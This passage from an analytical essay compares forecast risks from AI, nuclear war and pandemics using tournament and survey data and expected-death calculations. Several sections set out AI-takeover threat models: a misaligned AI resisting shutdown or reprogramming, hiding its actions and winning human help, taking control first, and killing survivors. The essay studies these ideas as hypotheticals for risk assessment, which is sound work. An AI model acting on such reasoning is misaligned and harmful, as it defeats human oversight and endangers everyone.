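Some evidence points to a less extreme pace. Lifland's group had earlier published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised that figure to about 75%, which is still very fast.

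The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) presented four types of OECD scenario for AI in 2030 and described all four as plausible. In the slowest, progress stalls after 2025 and AI remains unreliable and dependent on human help. AI's gains during 2026 are strong evidence against a stall that early.

The evidence therefore favours LEAP's rapid scenario over its slow one, at least for software and research. It is weaker for the rapid scenario as a whole, which also requires AI to match the best humans at physical tasks, because none of these measurements covers such tasks.

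LEAP's overall forecasts seem to give rapid progress much less weight. Without assuming a scenario, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' figures for an AI-related catastrophe as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. If the slow and rapid scenarios were the only possibilities, the 2% would imply a one-in-four chance of rapid progress, since 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. A three-in-four chance of rapid progress would give 4%. These calculations are rough because medians do not combine exactly and progress could fall between the two scenarios.

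### The XPT's forecasts of AI progress

The XPT's organisers tested how much its forecasts depended on the arrival of advanced AI. In a survey after the tournament, they asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arise by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly. Hadshar reports that the median extinction risk by 2100 among 78 superforecasters rose from 0.225% to 1%. The domain experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from the tournament's published medians because only some participants answered the follow-up.)

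Part of this increase may come from a change in wording. The original question was about extinction caused by AI, but the follow-up, as Hadshar quotes it, was about "human extinction" with no cause named. In the main tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was already 1%.

Superforecasters already ranked AI first for extinction by 2100, so a higher AI figure would only widen its lead. A higher figure could matter more for catastrophes with survivors, where they ranked nuclear weapons first, but the follow-up did not cover those. If their 2.13% for an AI catastrophe rose by the same factor as their AI extinction figure, it would reach about 9.5%, more than twice their 4% for nuclear weapons. But nobody knows whether it would rise that much, and AGI could also make nuclear war more likely.

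In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's early questions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to results that AI later achieved.

| Test of AI | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
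| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on some other technologies. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts may have expected technology in general to advance faster, which helped them on AI but hurt them on carbon capture. This would fit the two groups' nearly identical overall accuracy.

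These results are a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' 2022 views on how soon advanced AI would arrive. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9%. The results are much weaker evidence about how dangerous advanced AI would be once it existed, because a person can underestimate the speed of AI progress and still be right that people will keep AI under control.

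### From 2030 to 2100

The XPT's participants also forecast risks for earlier dates than 2100. These are the superforecasters' medians.

| Hazard | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Extinction by 2030 | Extinction by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.50% | 1.83% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 0.0001% | 0.03% |

For catastrophe, nuclear weapons were 50 times as likely a cause as AI by 2030, but only two and a half times as likely by 2050 and less than twice as likely by 2100. For extinction, the order reversed. Nuclear weapons were ten times as likely a cause as AI by 2030, whereas AI was three times as likely by 2050 and five times as likely by 2100. The group that ranked AI first for extinction over the century therefore ranked it behind nuclear weapons for the first eight years. (The 2030 extinction figures are one in 100,000 and one in a million, and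 forecasters have little practice with chances that small.)

The two hazards grow differently because nuclear war could break out in any year that countries have nuclear weapons, while most of the AI risk depended on AI that did not yet exist when the forecasts were made. The superforecasters' nuclear catastrophe forecasts average about 0.06% a year up to 2030, 0.07% a year from then to 2050 and 0.04% a year after that. Their AI forecasts average about 0.001% a year up to 2030, then rise to 0.036% and fall to 0.028% after 2050.

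### Recurring and one-time risks

Some people treat advanced AI as a single dangerous transition. On this view, humanity either loses control of the first very powerful systems or learns to manage them, and most of the danger then passes. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, separates risks that make sense as a chance per year from those better expressed as a chance per event, such as an invention.

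The difference matters most over long periods. If a disaster has the same probability *p* every year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is one minus the chance of getting through every year safely. Suppose that a nuclear catastrophe has a constant 0.05% chance a year, which is close to the superforecasters' rate. Suppose also that the AI transition happens only once, at some point between 10 and 75 years from now, and has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe. (The 5% is invented.)

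| Window | Nuclear catastrophe | AI catastrophe | More likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.5% | 0% | Nuclear |
| 75 years | 3.7% | 5% | AI |
| 300 years | 13.9% | 5% | Nuclear |

The order changes twice, although neither hazard becomes more or less dangerous. Nuclear war catches up with AI again after about 103 years. If the AI transition happened within the first ten years instead, AI would lead by ten to one in the shortest window, and the other two rows would stay the same. In this example, faster AI progress changes the ranking only in the shortest window.

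But AI may remain dangerous after the transition. Developers would keep building new systems, any of which might escape control, and governments or terrorists could misuse them. AI would then pose a risk every year, and the figures in the table's AI column would keep rising after year 75. Freitas Groff allows for both possibilities by estimating the risk of a major AI disaster over 10 years, over 50 years and per event.

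The XPT's follow-up offers some support for this reply. The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction, assuming AGI by 2070, was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. Two-thirds of the risk therefore came after 2100, at least 30 years after AGI arrived. The domain experts' figure rose only from 6% to 7%, which looks more like a one-time danger. Neither result is conclusive, because the question didn't specify a cause of extinction and a loss of control in the 2060s could take more than a century to end in extinction.

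The nuclear column is questionable too, because it assumes a constant risk over 300 years, and countries could disarm or develop worse weapons in that time. AI could also change the risk of war. One Samotsvety forecaster thought superintelligence would make a very deadly war much more likely. Raising the chance of superintelligence within ten years from 40% to 80% would raise that forecaster's figure for war from 39% to 53%. The same change would raise the group's highest AI forecast from 40% to 60%, so faster progress can raise both risks.

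### Thresholds that mix deaths with money

Some surveys of AI alone report much higher probabilities over short periods. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-caused event would kill 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. In the XPT, by contrast, superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts for AI catastrophe and extinction.

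Experts and superforecasters both thought that, if such an event happened by 2050, there was a 25% chance it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance it would happen by 2035. For the median expert, this implies an overall probability of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The causes they mentioned most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

The other large survey is the MIT study of 272 experts, which Noetel and co-authors conducted in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 for the kinds of AI risk they knew about. Assuming that companies and governments carried on as usual, they gave mean estimates of 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks,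 and 18% for the concentration of power. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the first two estimates fell to 12%, but none of the estimates for the 24 risks fell below 5%.

*These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (Axios, 2026) reported a one-in-five chance that within five years AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do mass harm, possibly killing millions. The study it covered used a much broader threshold, which included financial losses above $100 billion as well as deaths above a million. The severity scale published by MIT FutureTech also includes a total surveillance state and the worldwide collapse of democracy. If a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts had to rate it by the most severe.

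The probability of "deaths or money" is at least as high as the probability of the deaths alone, and it can be far higher. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks could combine a 20% chance of a ruinous cyberattack that kills few people with a 1% chance of an attack that kills a million, or those two probabilities could be reversed. Only the probability of a million deaths is comparable to a forecast of a million deaths from war or a pandemic, and it can't be worked out from the published figure.

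Applying the same mixed threshold to every hazard would be fairer, but it would produce a different ranking. Wars kill more than 50 people every year, so war would almost certainly meet LEAP's threshold. A single severe hurricane can do $100 billion of damage, so storms could rank high on a list meant to show threats to human life. The two AI surveys are not comparable with each other either, since LEAP's threshold pairs $100 billion in damage with 50 deaths and the MIT study's pairs it with a million deaths.

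Adding the study's 24 probabilities would not give a valid total for AI, because one disaster could count under several of the risks. Noetel and co-authors also warn against direct comparison with forecasting tournaments such as the XPT, where a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths. The tournament forecasts they cite for 2030 range from 0.01% to 0.35%.

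## Why is AI's forecast risk concentrated in the worst outcomes?

As the death threshold rises, AI's forecast probability usually falls less steeply than other hazards' probabilities do, so its extinction share (the probability of extinction divided by that of a global catastrophe) is usually higher. The XPT superforecasters' median forecasts for AI by 2100 were 0.38% for extinction and 2.13% for catastrophe, a share of about 18%. For nuclear weapons, the medians were 0.074% and 4%, a share of about 1.9%.

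The table repeats the calculation for other hazards and forecasters. In the 2008 column, the lower level of harm is a billion deaths instead of a tenth of humanity.

| Hazard | XPT superforecasters | XPT domain experts | Oxford survey, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 18% | 25% | 100% |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.9% | 7% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1.3% | 33% | 20% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.2% | 1.2% | 1% |

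AI has the highest extinction share in two of the three columns. In the third, engineered pathogens have the highest, at 33%. That figure comes from the panel of only seven biorisk experts, so it is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a high extinction share is unique to AI.

These are ratios of medians, which can differ greatly from the median of the forecasters' individual ratios. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 10%, and the chance of extinction at 0.9%, 0.02% and 0.1%. The medians are 2% and 0.1%, so the ratio of medians is 5%. But the individual ratios are 90%, 1% and 1%, with a median of 1%. Similarly, the 100% in the 2008 column shows only that both medians were 5%, not that an AI that killed a billion people would always go on to kill everyone.

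AI's share also varies with the date and the forecaster. Among superforecasters it was 1% by 2030, 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100. Hadshar gives separate medians for the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts. These imply lower shares by 2100, about 5% for the superforecasters in that group and 8% for its five AI experts. The AI experts' 8% is barely above the nuclear specialists' 7% for nuclear weapons.

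### The limits of nuclear war

In the opinion article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes working with an engineer and a mathematician to find out whether AI could kill every human using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. The limits they found for nuclear weapons apply no matter who fires them. Nine countries own a little over 12,000 warheads, too few to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the world's farmland. Even if the warheads exploded over the places with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

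A real war would probably fall well short of that. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that XPT forecasters expected a war between great powers to strike mainly the Northern Hemisphere. They thought the Arctic tundra and isolated Pacific islands were unlikely targets.

Most of the deaths in the worst nuclear war scenarios come from famine. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, explains how war could lead to famine. Burning cities produce soot. Rain soon removes it from the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years. It blocks sunlight and cools the surface, and harvests can fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

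If a war between Russia and the United States killed over 5 billion people, as the higher estimate has it, about 3 billion would still be alive. Some regions would suffer much less than others. Vasco Grilo, who writes about catastrophic risk on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that in the same modelling study, Australia's output of major crops and sea fish is 24% above normal in the second year of a winter caused by 150 million tonnes of soot.

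Researchers disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would send into the stratosphere, starting with how large the war would be. According to the National Academies, many older studies assumed that countries would fire tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than now exist. Some also assumed that countries would use their whole arsenals, when about half is more likely. The physics is uncertain too. A blast can put out fires or leave smouldering rubble that starts bigger ones. Rain would also wash out some of the rising smoke, but nobody knows how much.

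Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at the American laboratories that design nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests influence their scientists' judgment. Some XPT forecasters instead suspected bias in nuclear winter research, because many of the researchers have also campaigned for arms control. Neither suspicion shows which models are right. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

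Specialists and superforecasters disagreed more about extinction than about smaller catastrophes. The XPT's nuclear specialists gave a nuclear catastrophe twice the probability that superforecasters did, but gave nuclear extinction more than seven times the probability. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

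### The limits of pandemics

A pathogen multiplies as it spreads, so its supply is not fixed, as an arsenal's is, but it still has to reach people and kill them. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural disease could be the main cause of human extinction, since it would have to infect nearly everyone and kill or sterilise almost all of them. Vermeer calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive.

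High lethality can also slow a disease's spread. The number of people each patient infects is roughly the number infected per day times the number of days the patient is infectious. A patient who infects one person every two days for ten days infects five people. If the disease kills within a day, the same patient infects only 0.5 people on average, and the outbreak dies out. A long period without symptoms removes this limit, because patients can infect many others before they fall ill. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one scenario in which a pathogen spreads to most of humanity this way.

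Epidemics also tend to end before they reach everyone, because they run short of new people to infect. In the simplest model, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. The share of people who escape infection, *s*, then satisfies *s* = e^(−*R*(1 − *s*)), where *R* is the average number of people each patient infects at the start. If *R* is 5, about 0.7% of people escape, or nearly 60 million. For fewer than 5,000 people to survive, *R* would have to be above 14, about as high as for measles, and the disease would have to kill every patient.

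Real populations are harder to reach than this model implies. One XPT team estimated that about 10,000 people live in uncontacted tribes, and another argued that a single completely isolated tribe could keep humanity going through the most extreme bioweapon. Other people would deliberately isolate themselves once they learned of the disease. Vermeer considers this the main obstacle to extinction by pandemic.

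None of these limits is absolute. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that diseases brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. Vermeer's team concluded that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that together would kill nearly everyone they infected, and that AI could help spread them worldwide quickly. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life, because they feared the bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. These possibilities help explain why engineered pathogens have a higher extinction share than natural ones in every column of the table.

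Few attackers would want to kill everyone. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to weaponize anthrax, wanted to wipe out all of humanity except its own several thousand members.

### Why harm from AI might continue

The main argument for AI's high extinction share starts with an AI whose goals conflict with what people want. Unlike a virus or a warhead, such an AI might look for a way around a quarantine or go back for people who survived its first attack.

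One XPT team, quoted by Hadshar, argued that such an AI would expect people to shut it down or reprogram it once they noticed what it was doing. Either would prevent it from achieving its goals, whatever they were, so it would have a reason to stop people from interfering. Killing a tenth of humanity would not remove the threat, because the more than 7 billion survivors would have a strong reason to destroy the AI. It would therefore have a motive to keep killing, at least until nobody could fight back or rebuild.

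The AI could also change its methods when people defended themselves. If isolation protected some communities from a pathogen, the AI could release another or attack their food supply. Vermeer's team found one method that isolation would not stop, the release of industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, would make the planet too hot to live on.

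A reply to Vermeer goes further. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of such risks, argues that an AI would not have to kill everyone directly. It could take control first. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and a country of 9 million surrendered. That is roughly one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could then bring about extinction by any method and over any length of time. (It might also let people live, which would be a different kind of catastrophe.)

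Vermeer's analysis suggests that harm from an AI could stop short of extinction if the AI still depended on people. His team concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if it had four things: the goal of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep going without people. It would need the last of these because it would still have to act after society began to collapse. If it relied on people to run power stations and repair computers, killing them could disable it before it finished. The risk that AI harm continues to extinction should therefore grow as robots replace human workers. The Existential Risk Observatory replies that capable robots may not be far off, and that an AI could hire or persuade people to do some of the work.

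The argument applies only to AI that acts against people on its own initiative. XPT forecasters also described AI making nuclear war more likely or helping somebody release a pathogen. Such disasters would mostly have the same limits as other wars and pandemics. Suppose half of all AI catastrophes are of this kind and have an extinction share of 2%. For AI's overall share to be 18%, the other half would need a share of 34%. A forecaster who expects mostly misuse should therefore give AI a lower extinction share than one who expects mostly loss of control.

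AI's share may also be high because moderate AI accidents rarely count as global catastrophes, which must kill more than 800 million people within five years. One XPT team noted that killing that many people so quickly is difficult. A faulty system that crashed a power grid would probably kill far fewer. The AI disasters that do count would tend to involve very powerful systems, which would be better able to kill the survivors.

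### Would an AI pursue the last survivors?

According to Hadshar, perhaps the most common objection among XPT forecasters was that killing all but 5,000 people is extremely hard. About 2 million people live in the Sahara. Others live on small islands or in remote forests, and an AI would have to find nearly all of them.

Many forecasters also doubted that an AI would have a reason to try to exterminate humanity. One team argued that it would hardly bother to kill people in remote places, who, like raccoons, would pose no threat to it. Another said the same of an AI that wanted only to avoid being switched off. Some thought an AI would find people useful and prefer to control them, or would look for resources in space.

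Forecasters on the other side answered that people could die as a side effect. An AI might lower the amount of oxygen in the air to stop metal from corroding, or cool the planet because computers work better in the cold. It might use up resources that people need, or kill people while fighting another AI. A change to the whole atmosphere would reach people in the Sahara and on the islands without the AI having to find them. This answers the objection about the effort of finding everyone, but it assumes an AI powerful enough to transform the planet, and killing a tenth of humanity would take far less power. The Existential Risk Observatory argues that an AI in control would have plenty of time, which addresses the difficulty of killing everyone but doesn't explain why an AI would do it.

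Accepting the objection about remote populations lowers the estimated chance of extinction but barely changes that of a smaller catastrophe, so extinction makes up a smaller share of the forecast risk from AI. Other objections would lower both estimates. Some forecasters expected the armed forces of several countries to attack a hostile AI while it was still trying to gain control of factories and mines. Some also thought that AI would improve defences, for example by speeding up vaccine development. Their opponents replied that one careless developer could be enough to cause a disaster, and that an AI able to improve itself might become too capable to stop.

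Smaller disasters might also lead governments to act before a larger one, as some members of the LEAP panel expected. But XPT forecasters who expected AI to improve suddenly thought people might get only a few chances to make powerful systems safe. If both groups are partly right, early warnings would prevent many slow-building disasters but few sudden ones. The total risk would fall, but extinction could make up a larger share of what remained.

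### Has the nuclear tail been exaggerated?

Grilo estimated the chance that each of several kinds of catastrophe would cause human extinction this century. He started from Metaculus forecasts of the population falling by more than 10% and by more than 95%. For the chance that the survivors would die out, he used guesses by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez, which depend on how many people die and whether the disaster also damages infrastructure or the climate. He added his own guesses about how often each kind of catastrophe would do such damage.

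| Hazard | Population falls by over 10% | Population falls by over 95% | Chance of extinction after a fall of over 95% | Extinction from any fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 9.6% | 7.2% | 39% | 2.84% |
| Nuclear war | 9.6% | 0.38% | 43% | 0.30% |
| Synthetic biology | 9.6% | 0.86% | 25% | 0.22% |

The three hazards are equally likely to kill a tenth of humanity in the forecasts Grilo used, but he estimates that AI is more than nine times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Almost all of that difference comes from the third column. The fourth column is slightly higher for nuclear war, because its survivors would be more likely to face a damaged climate. Grilo's estimates therefore rely on the Metaculus forecasters' belief that AI disasters tend to be extreme, and do not test it.

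In later work, Grilo argues that forecasters greatly exaggerate the chance of nuclear extinction. He writes that people tend to choose figures between 1% and 99% for events they do not understand well, when the true probability could be a millionth or less. He puts the chance of extinction from nuclear war between 2025 and 2050 at about 6 in a trillion per year. At that rate, the chance over 77 years would be several million times lower than the 0.30% in the table.

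In the first of the estimate's two calculations, Grilo multiplies a 1.31% yearly chance that somebody uses a nuclear weapon in war, a 4.22% chance that the world then produces too little food, and a one-in-a-million chance that the shortage leads to extinction. The result is about 6 in 10 billion a year. The first two factors alone give 0.055% a year, close to the XPT superforecasters' rate for a nuclear catastrophe, so Grilo and the superforecasters disagree mainly about how likely such a catastrophe is to lead to extinction. Grilo based the one-in-a-million figure on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, which is about a million years. But that is the risk in an ordinary year, and the risk during a worldwide famine could be much higher.

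Other evidence suggests that the superforecasters' extinction share of 1.9% is too high. Luke Oman, who co-wrote a 2007 study of nuclear winter, guessed that 150 million tonnes of soot would have a 0.001% to 0.01% chance of causing extinction. Even the top of that range is less than a hundredth of the superforecasters' share. That upper figure is still a hundred times Grilo's one in a million, although Grilo's estimate also covers milder winters.

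The second calculation uses past wars. Grilo took records of combatants killed each year from 1816 to 2014, as a share of the world's population, and fitted 111 types of statistical curve to the deadliest tenth of years. He then extended the curves to the point where everyone dies and took the median of the 100 that fitted best, which gave an extinction risk of about 6 in 100 trillion per year. This method assumes that future wars will follow the pattern of past ones and that combatants make up half of all war deaths. Under the second assumption, the deadliest year on record killed about 0.3% of humanity, so the curves must extend to a death toll more than 300 times larger than any in the data.

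Stephen Clare, a researcher who had earlier put the chance of an extinction-level war this century at about 1%, accepted that this estimate was too high but thought Grilo's was far too low. He argued that globalisation and new technologies such as machine guns and bombs had made the Second World War far deadlier than earlier wars, and that the range of possible death tolls had shifted again since then. He also objected to treating each year as a separate event, because a major war lasts several years. Another critic pointed out that the same method, applied to deaths from asteroids over the past 200 years, would make a deadly impact look almost impossible.

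The choice of average affects the estimate even more. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that when the right curve is unknown, something close to the mean is better than the median. For the 100 best curves, the mean is 0.132% a year, about 20 billion times the median. Grilo replied that a few extreme curves dominate the mean. The power law, a common type of curve, gives a yearly extinction risk of 0.0122%, which implies that war kills everyone in about 15% of the years in which it kills at least a tenth of humanity. Grilo thought that share was far too high, and Clare acknowledged that his own estimate might therefore be ten times too high.

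Aaron Clauset, who has studied the statistics of war for two decades, told Grilo that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science". Grilo says his estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. They still show that the record of past wars gives little support to a nuclear extinction risk as high as the XPT's.

AI has no comparable record. Grilo estimates the risk of extinction from AI at 0.001% a year. He starts from the same lifespan of mammal species and adds his own judgment about how AI differs from past threats. His estimate is close to the XPT superforecasters' average annual rate up to 2050, but his estimate for nuclear war is about 600,000 times lower than theirs. If he is right about both, the ratio of AI extinction risk to nuclear extinction risk is far larger than the tournament's forecasts imply.

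## Which hazard leads when forecasts are turned into expected deaths?

The XPT superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a higher probability than AI of causing a global catastrophe, but a lower probability of causing extinction. Expected deaths combine both forecasts in one ranking by weighting each possible death toll by its probability. Whether AI or nuclear weapons ranks higher depends on the average death toll in a catastrophe that leaves survivors, which the tournament did not ask forecasters to estimate.

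### The formula

Suppose that *N* people are alive, and that by some date a hazard has probability *c* of causing a global catastrophe and probability *e* of causing extinction. The catastrophe figure is cumulative and already includes extinction, so the chance of a catastrophe with survivors is *c* − *e*. If such a catastrophe kills an average share *s* of humanity, it contributes *N* × (*c* − *e*) × *s* deaths. Extinction kills everyone and contributes *N* × *e*. Adding the two gives:

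Expected deaths = *N* × (*e* + (*c* − *e*) × *s*)

The XPT counts a disaster as a global catastrophe only if it kills more than 10% of people within five years, so *s* must be above 10% and the formula leaves out deaths from smaller disasters. It also assumes a fixed population and at most one catastrophe per hazard. It treats every extinction as a catastrophe, although a population that dwindled slowly to below 5,000 would meet the XPT's definition of extinction but not its definition of a catastrophe.

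### The 14% crossing point

For AI, the superforecasters' median probabilities by 2100 were 0.38% for extinction and 2.13% for catastrophe, which leaves 1.75% for a catastrophe with survivors. If that kind of catastrophe kills 10% of people, the expected share of people killed is 0.38% plus 0.175%, or about 44 million of 8 billion people. The same calculation gives 37 million for nuclear weapons.

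The figure of 44 million deaths from AI is an average over all the possibilities, not a prediction that AI will kill that many people. On these forecasts, there is a 98% chance of no AI catastrophe and a small chance of billions of deaths.

The table repeats the calculation for AI, nuclear weapons and the two kinds of pathogen, in millions of expected deaths by 2100.

| Hazard | Superforecasters, *s* = 10% | Superforecasters, *s* = 20% | Domain experts, *s* = 10% | Domain experts, *s* = 20% |
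|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 44 | 58 | 312 | 384 |
| Nuclear weapons | 37 | 69 | 104 | 163 |
| Engineered pathogens | 7 | 13 | 96 | 112 |
| Natural pathogens | 8 | 16 | 8 | 14 |

Using the superforecasters' figures, AI leads in expected deaths if a catastrophe with survivors kills 10% of people, but nuclear weapons lead if it kills 20%. The two hazards are equal when 0.38% + 1.75% × *s* = 0.074% + 3.926% × *s*, where *s* is the share of people killed in such a catastrophe. This gives an *s* of about 14%, or 1.1 billion deaths. Above that point, the greater chance of a nuclear catastrophe outweighs the greater chance of extinction from AI.

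A hazard can therefore be less likely than another to cause a global catastrophe and still have more expected deaths. Even a very small probability of extinction adds many expected deaths when multiplied by everyone alive. At an *s* of 10%, extinction accounts for 30 million of AI's 44 million expected deaths but only 6 million of the 37 million from nuclear weapons.

Hadshar infers from the catastrophe forecasts that superforecasters consider AI half as dangerous as nuclear weapons. That is a fair comparison of their chances of killing a tenth of humanity. For expected deaths, it would be roughly true only if nearly every catastrophe killed nearly everyone. Even at an *s* of 50%, AI's expected deaths are 100 million, about 61% of the 163 million for nuclear weapons.

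The crossing point is sensitive to the extinction forecast for AI. If that forecast were 0.19% instead of 0.38%, with nothing else changed, nuclear weapons would lead at every toll above 10%. If it were 0.76%, AI would lead until *s* reached about 27%. Because people have so little practice estimating probabilities this small, the superforecasters' figures are better read as a near tie than as evidence that either hazard ranks higher.

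The Metaculus forecasts from about 2021 are a clearer example of a hazard ranking lower as a cause of catastrophe but higher in expected deaths. In these forecasts, AI was slightly less likely than nuclear war to kill at least 10% of people, but much more likely to reduce the population by at least 95%. If we count only the minimum deaths for each outcome, AI's expected toll is about 160 million and nuclear war's is about 53 million.

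### The experts' larger gap

With the domain experts' figures, AI leads nuclear weapons at every value of *s*. AI specialists gave AI a higher chance of causing extinction than nuclear specialists gave nuclear weapons (3% versus 0.55%), and a higher chance of causing a catastrophe with survivors (9% versus 7.45%). Because AI is ahead on both, it leads in expected deaths whatever toll is assumed for a catastrophe with survivors, as long as the toll is the same for both hazards.

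When *s* is 10%, engineered pathogens account for 96 million expected deaths, close to the 104 million for nuclear weapons, even though Williams reports a catastrophe forecast of only 3% for pathogens and 8% for nuclear weapons. The reason is again the chance of extinction, which the panel of only seven biorisk experts put at 1%.

The nuclear total varies little between groups of experts. At an *s* of 10%, the Forecasting Research Institute's nuclear forecasts from experts in other fields imply 78 million expected deaths, and those from people who study existential risk in general imply 108 million. AI's total varies far more. The medians of the five AI experts who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts imply 41 million expected deaths, about an eighth of the figure for all the AI experts and less than half of the nuclear specialists' figure for nuclear weapons.

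AI's lead also needs time to appear. These are the totals for earlier dates, in millions, with *s* at 10%.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: AI | 0.09 | 8 | 44 |
| Superforecasters: nuclear weapons | 4.1 | 15 | 37 |
| Domain experts: AI | 4.2 | 119 | 312 |
| Domain experts: nuclear weapons | 9.4 | 36 | 104 |

Nuclear weapons lead in expected deaths up to 2030 in both groups' forecasts. By 2050, the experts' forecasts imply more than three times as many expected deaths from AI as from nuclear weapons, while the superforecasters' still imply almost twice as many from nuclear weapons as from AI. The forecasts date from 2022, and AI has since advanced faster than either group expected, so AI probably takes the lead earlier than they imply.

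### Different hazards, different tolls

So far *s* has been the same for every hazard. This simplifies the calculation but is unlikely to be true, because a nuclear famine and an attempted AI takeover would kill people in different ways and stop for different reasons. On the superforecasters' figures, nuclear weapons equal AI in expected deaths if their average toll is 7.8% of humanity plus about 0.45 times AI's average toll.

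| If AI catastrophes with survivors kill | Nuclear catastrophes with survivors must kill |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12% |
| 25% | 19% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 90% | 48% |

The average tolls in the nuclear column are not hard to reach if the more severe models of nuclear winter are right. In those models, a war between India and Pakistan kills more than 25% of humanity, and one between Russia and the United States kills more than 60%. Doubts about soot should mainly lower the chance of a nuclear catastrophe, not its average toll, because a war that killed 300 million people would not count as a global catastrophe. The superforecasters' 4% presumably already reflects such doubts. The wars that pass the threshold would tend to be those in which harvests failed, and an average toll of 12% or 14% seems low for them.

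Much less is known about the toll of an AI catastrophe. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* concludes that if AI systems with goals of their own took control, a large fraction of people would die but human extinction would be unlikely. That combination would lower *e* and raise *s*. The notes also suggest that whether 25% or 90% of people are expected to die in a takeover should make little difference to what anyone does, but it makes a large difference to AI's expected deaths. If those were the tolls of AI catastrophes with survivors, expected deaths would be 65 million at 25% and 156 million at 90%.

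In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin disagrees with Redwood's picture and expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. On that view, hardly any AI catastrophes leave survivors, so almost all of *c* is extinction and *s* barely matters. If all of the superforecasters' 2.13% were extinction, AI's expected deaths would be 170 million, and nuclear catastrophes with survivors would have to kill 52% of humanity on average to match it. The superforecasters evidently did not share this view, since more than four-fifths of their AI catastrophe risk comes from outcomes in which more than 5,000 people survive.

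A conditional forecast on Metaculus gives a rough middle figure. Its users gave a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would reduce the population by 95% or more. At the lowest tolls consistent with that forecast, the average AI catastrophe, counting those that kill everyone, kills 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 10%, or about 36% of people. Combined with the superforecasters' 2.13%, this gives AI at least 60 million expected deaths. Nuclear catastrophes with survivors would need an average toll of 17% to match that minimum. The calculation mixes two groups of forecasters, but it suggests that neither hazard has a secure lead when their tolls are allowed to differ.

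### War first, AI third in 2008

The survey by Sandberg and Bostrom gives median probabilities for 1 million dead, 1 billion dead and extinction. These are also cumulative, so the chance of a disaster between two levels is the difference between their probabilities. For all wars, the medians were 98%, 30% and 4%. The chance is therefore 68% for between 1 million and 1 billion deaths, 26% for at least 1 billion deaths with survivors, and 4% for extinction.

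The table shows expected deaths in millions, calculated from the lowest toll in each band and, for comparison with the XPT, a population of 8 billion. The totals include the band that starts at a million deaths, which adds less than a million expected deaths to each.

| Hazard | From extinction | From disasters with at least 1 billion dead and survivors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wars, including civil wars | 320 | 260 | 581 |
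| Nanotechnology weapons | 400 | 50 | 450 |
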